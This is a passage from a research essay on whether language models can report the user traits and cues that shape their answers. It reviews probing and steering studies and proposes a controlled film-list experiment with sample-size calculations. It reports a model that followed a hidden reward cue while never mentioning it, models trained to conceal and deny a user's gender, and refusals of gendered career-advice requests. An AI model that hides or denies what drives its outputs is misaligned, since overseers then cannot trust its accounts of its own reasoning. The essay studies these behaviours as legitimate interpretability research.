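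The steering result is weak evidence that Gemma doesn't use the information, because steering barely changed its answers even when it was asked directly whether outcomes were settled. Gemma called them settled 14% of the time without steering, 20% when steered towards "settled" and 12% when steered the other way. Steering this weak couldn't be expected to change Gemma's bets, even if those bets used the information.

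Some failures of this kind could come from using a probe's weights as the steering direction. For truthfulness and sentiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that the best direction for reading differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between average activations. But Walsh and Barkett used that difference, so their result needs another explanation.

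### The model denies a trait that can be read and that matters

A false denial would be the most worrying of these disagreements, but it is also the hardest to establish. Researchers need to read the trait from the model's internal state, show that changing it there changes the answer, and find that the same model denies using it.

Holmov and colleagues have good evidence for the first two. On Llama 3.1 8B, the projection of a user's vector onto the direction for harmful intent predicted refusal with 88% accuracy. When they steered the inferred intent from adversarial to benign, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Steering the user's gender instead had no more effect than a random change of the same size, so the fall was not just a result of disrupting the model. But Llama wasn't denying anything, since the method works only because the model answers questions about the user's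 intent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar case that doesn't involve a user trait. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the code, it always gave an odd number. Descriptions of its activations did mention the reward. The researchers edited these descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, then converted the edit into a steering direction. Steering with it produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction. This is strong evidence of silent influence, although the effect depended on the exact prompt. Claude was not asked about the reward, so its silence is an omission rather than a denial.

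Only the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to conceal a user's gender clearly deny knowledge that they use. Even when these models were asked directly for the gender, the researchers could read it from the activations in only some runs. In an earlier version of the experiment, training on few examples had biased the models' activations towards their secrets. In the models trained to hint at a secret word, this made the word unrealistically easy to read. The researchers fixed this by mixing in ten times as many unrelated chats. They expect knowledge that a model picks up in ordinary training to be more spread out and harder to find.

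Refusing to use a trait is also different from denying its influence. GPT-5 declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context, even though a user's sports affected which jobs it recommended. This is inconsistent, but GPT-5 didn't claim to have ignored the user's gender. In Zhong and colleagues' study, the famous researchers changed Claude's answers, but Claude hardly mentioned them in its reasoning. Nobody has yet read or altered the internal state behind that effect.

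Researchers should call a denial false only if they find the trait in the activations while the model writes the denial, as well as while it chooses the films. Otherwise the model may be repeating a stock reply without drawing on what it knows.

### Which of the psychologists' objections still apply?

Experiments on models avoid several practical problems that weaken experiments on people. Researchers can run thousands of trials, see what the same model answers without the cue, and clear its context between questions, provided they switch off any memory that carries notes between chats.

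More runs don't settle which awareness criterion to use. They also don't show why a model used the user's age after being told not to. It may have been unable to ignore the age, it may not have tried, or it may have misunderstood the request.

Shanks and St. John's information criterion, which requires a test to target the knowledge that produced the behaviour, also still applies. If the emoji led the model to suggest romance novels because the message sounded cheerful, asking the model about the user's gender would test the wrong knowledge, and so would a gender probe. Agreement between the two would be misleading, because both would measure something that accompanied the real cause.

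### A combined test of the film list

A single study on an open model could address most of these objections. Researchers would write many pairs of chats, each chat ending with a request for five films. One chat in each pair would contain cues to age, and the other would be identical except that a neutral detail replaces each cue, as Yan and colleagues did. A judge who sees only the list of films would record whether it includes a high-school comedy.

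Suppose that 20% of lists include one after the neutral chats and 25% after the cued chats. That difference would show that the cues change the films. The researchers would then run four more conditions:

| Condition | If the share is about 25% | If the share is about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Cued chat with "ignore my age" | The model fails to leave the influence out | The model can leave it out when told to |
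| Cued chat with the age direction ablated | The effect doesn't depend on this direction, or the model has a backup | The effect depends on this direction |
| Cued chat with a random ablation of the same size | Removing the age direction does more than disturb the model | Any disturbance removes the effect, so the result for the age direction means little |
| Neutral chat with activations patched in from the cued chat | The patched activations are enough to produce the effect | The effect reaches the films by another route |

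The age direction should come from separate chats with different cues, such as slang or retirement plans, so that it can't simply represent homework. Adding "ignore my age" to neutral chats would show what the instruction does by itself, and adding chats in which a teacher mentions pupils' homework would show whether homework vocabulary alone is enough to produce the results.

The last part is a question about the user's age, put to a separate copy of the model that has read the same chat. Using a copy prevents the question from influencing the films, and asking it before any list exists prevents the list from influencing the reply. The researchers should ask after both cued and neutral chats and compare the replies with the films using d′. Shares of 25% and 20% give:

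d′ = z(0.25) − z(0.20) = 0.17

If the copy answers "teenager" after 60% of cued chats and 50% of neutral ones, its d′ is 0.25, so the cues are easier to detect from its answers than from the films. When the effect on the films is this small, a dissociation is hard to demonstrate because even a poor report can match it. If the copy clearly identifies the teenagers, the model could have reported the trait but didn't volunteer it. If the copy can't tell the chats apart, and the other conditions suggest that the model uses age, that would be strong evidence of an influence the model can't report when asked that question.

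The study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 25% at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,100 conversations

The conversations must be independent, because running one conversation 1,100 times would only give a precise result for that conversation. Comparing matched conversations directly could reduce the number needed. Detecting a rise from 20% to 50% would take only about 36 conversations per condition, but showing that ablation removes half of a 5-point effect would take about 4,500.

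Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot could run only the neutral and cued chats, the exclusion instruction and the question about age. These tests could show an influence that the model doesn't report and doesn't leave out when told to, but not whether the model represents the user as a teenager when it picks the films.
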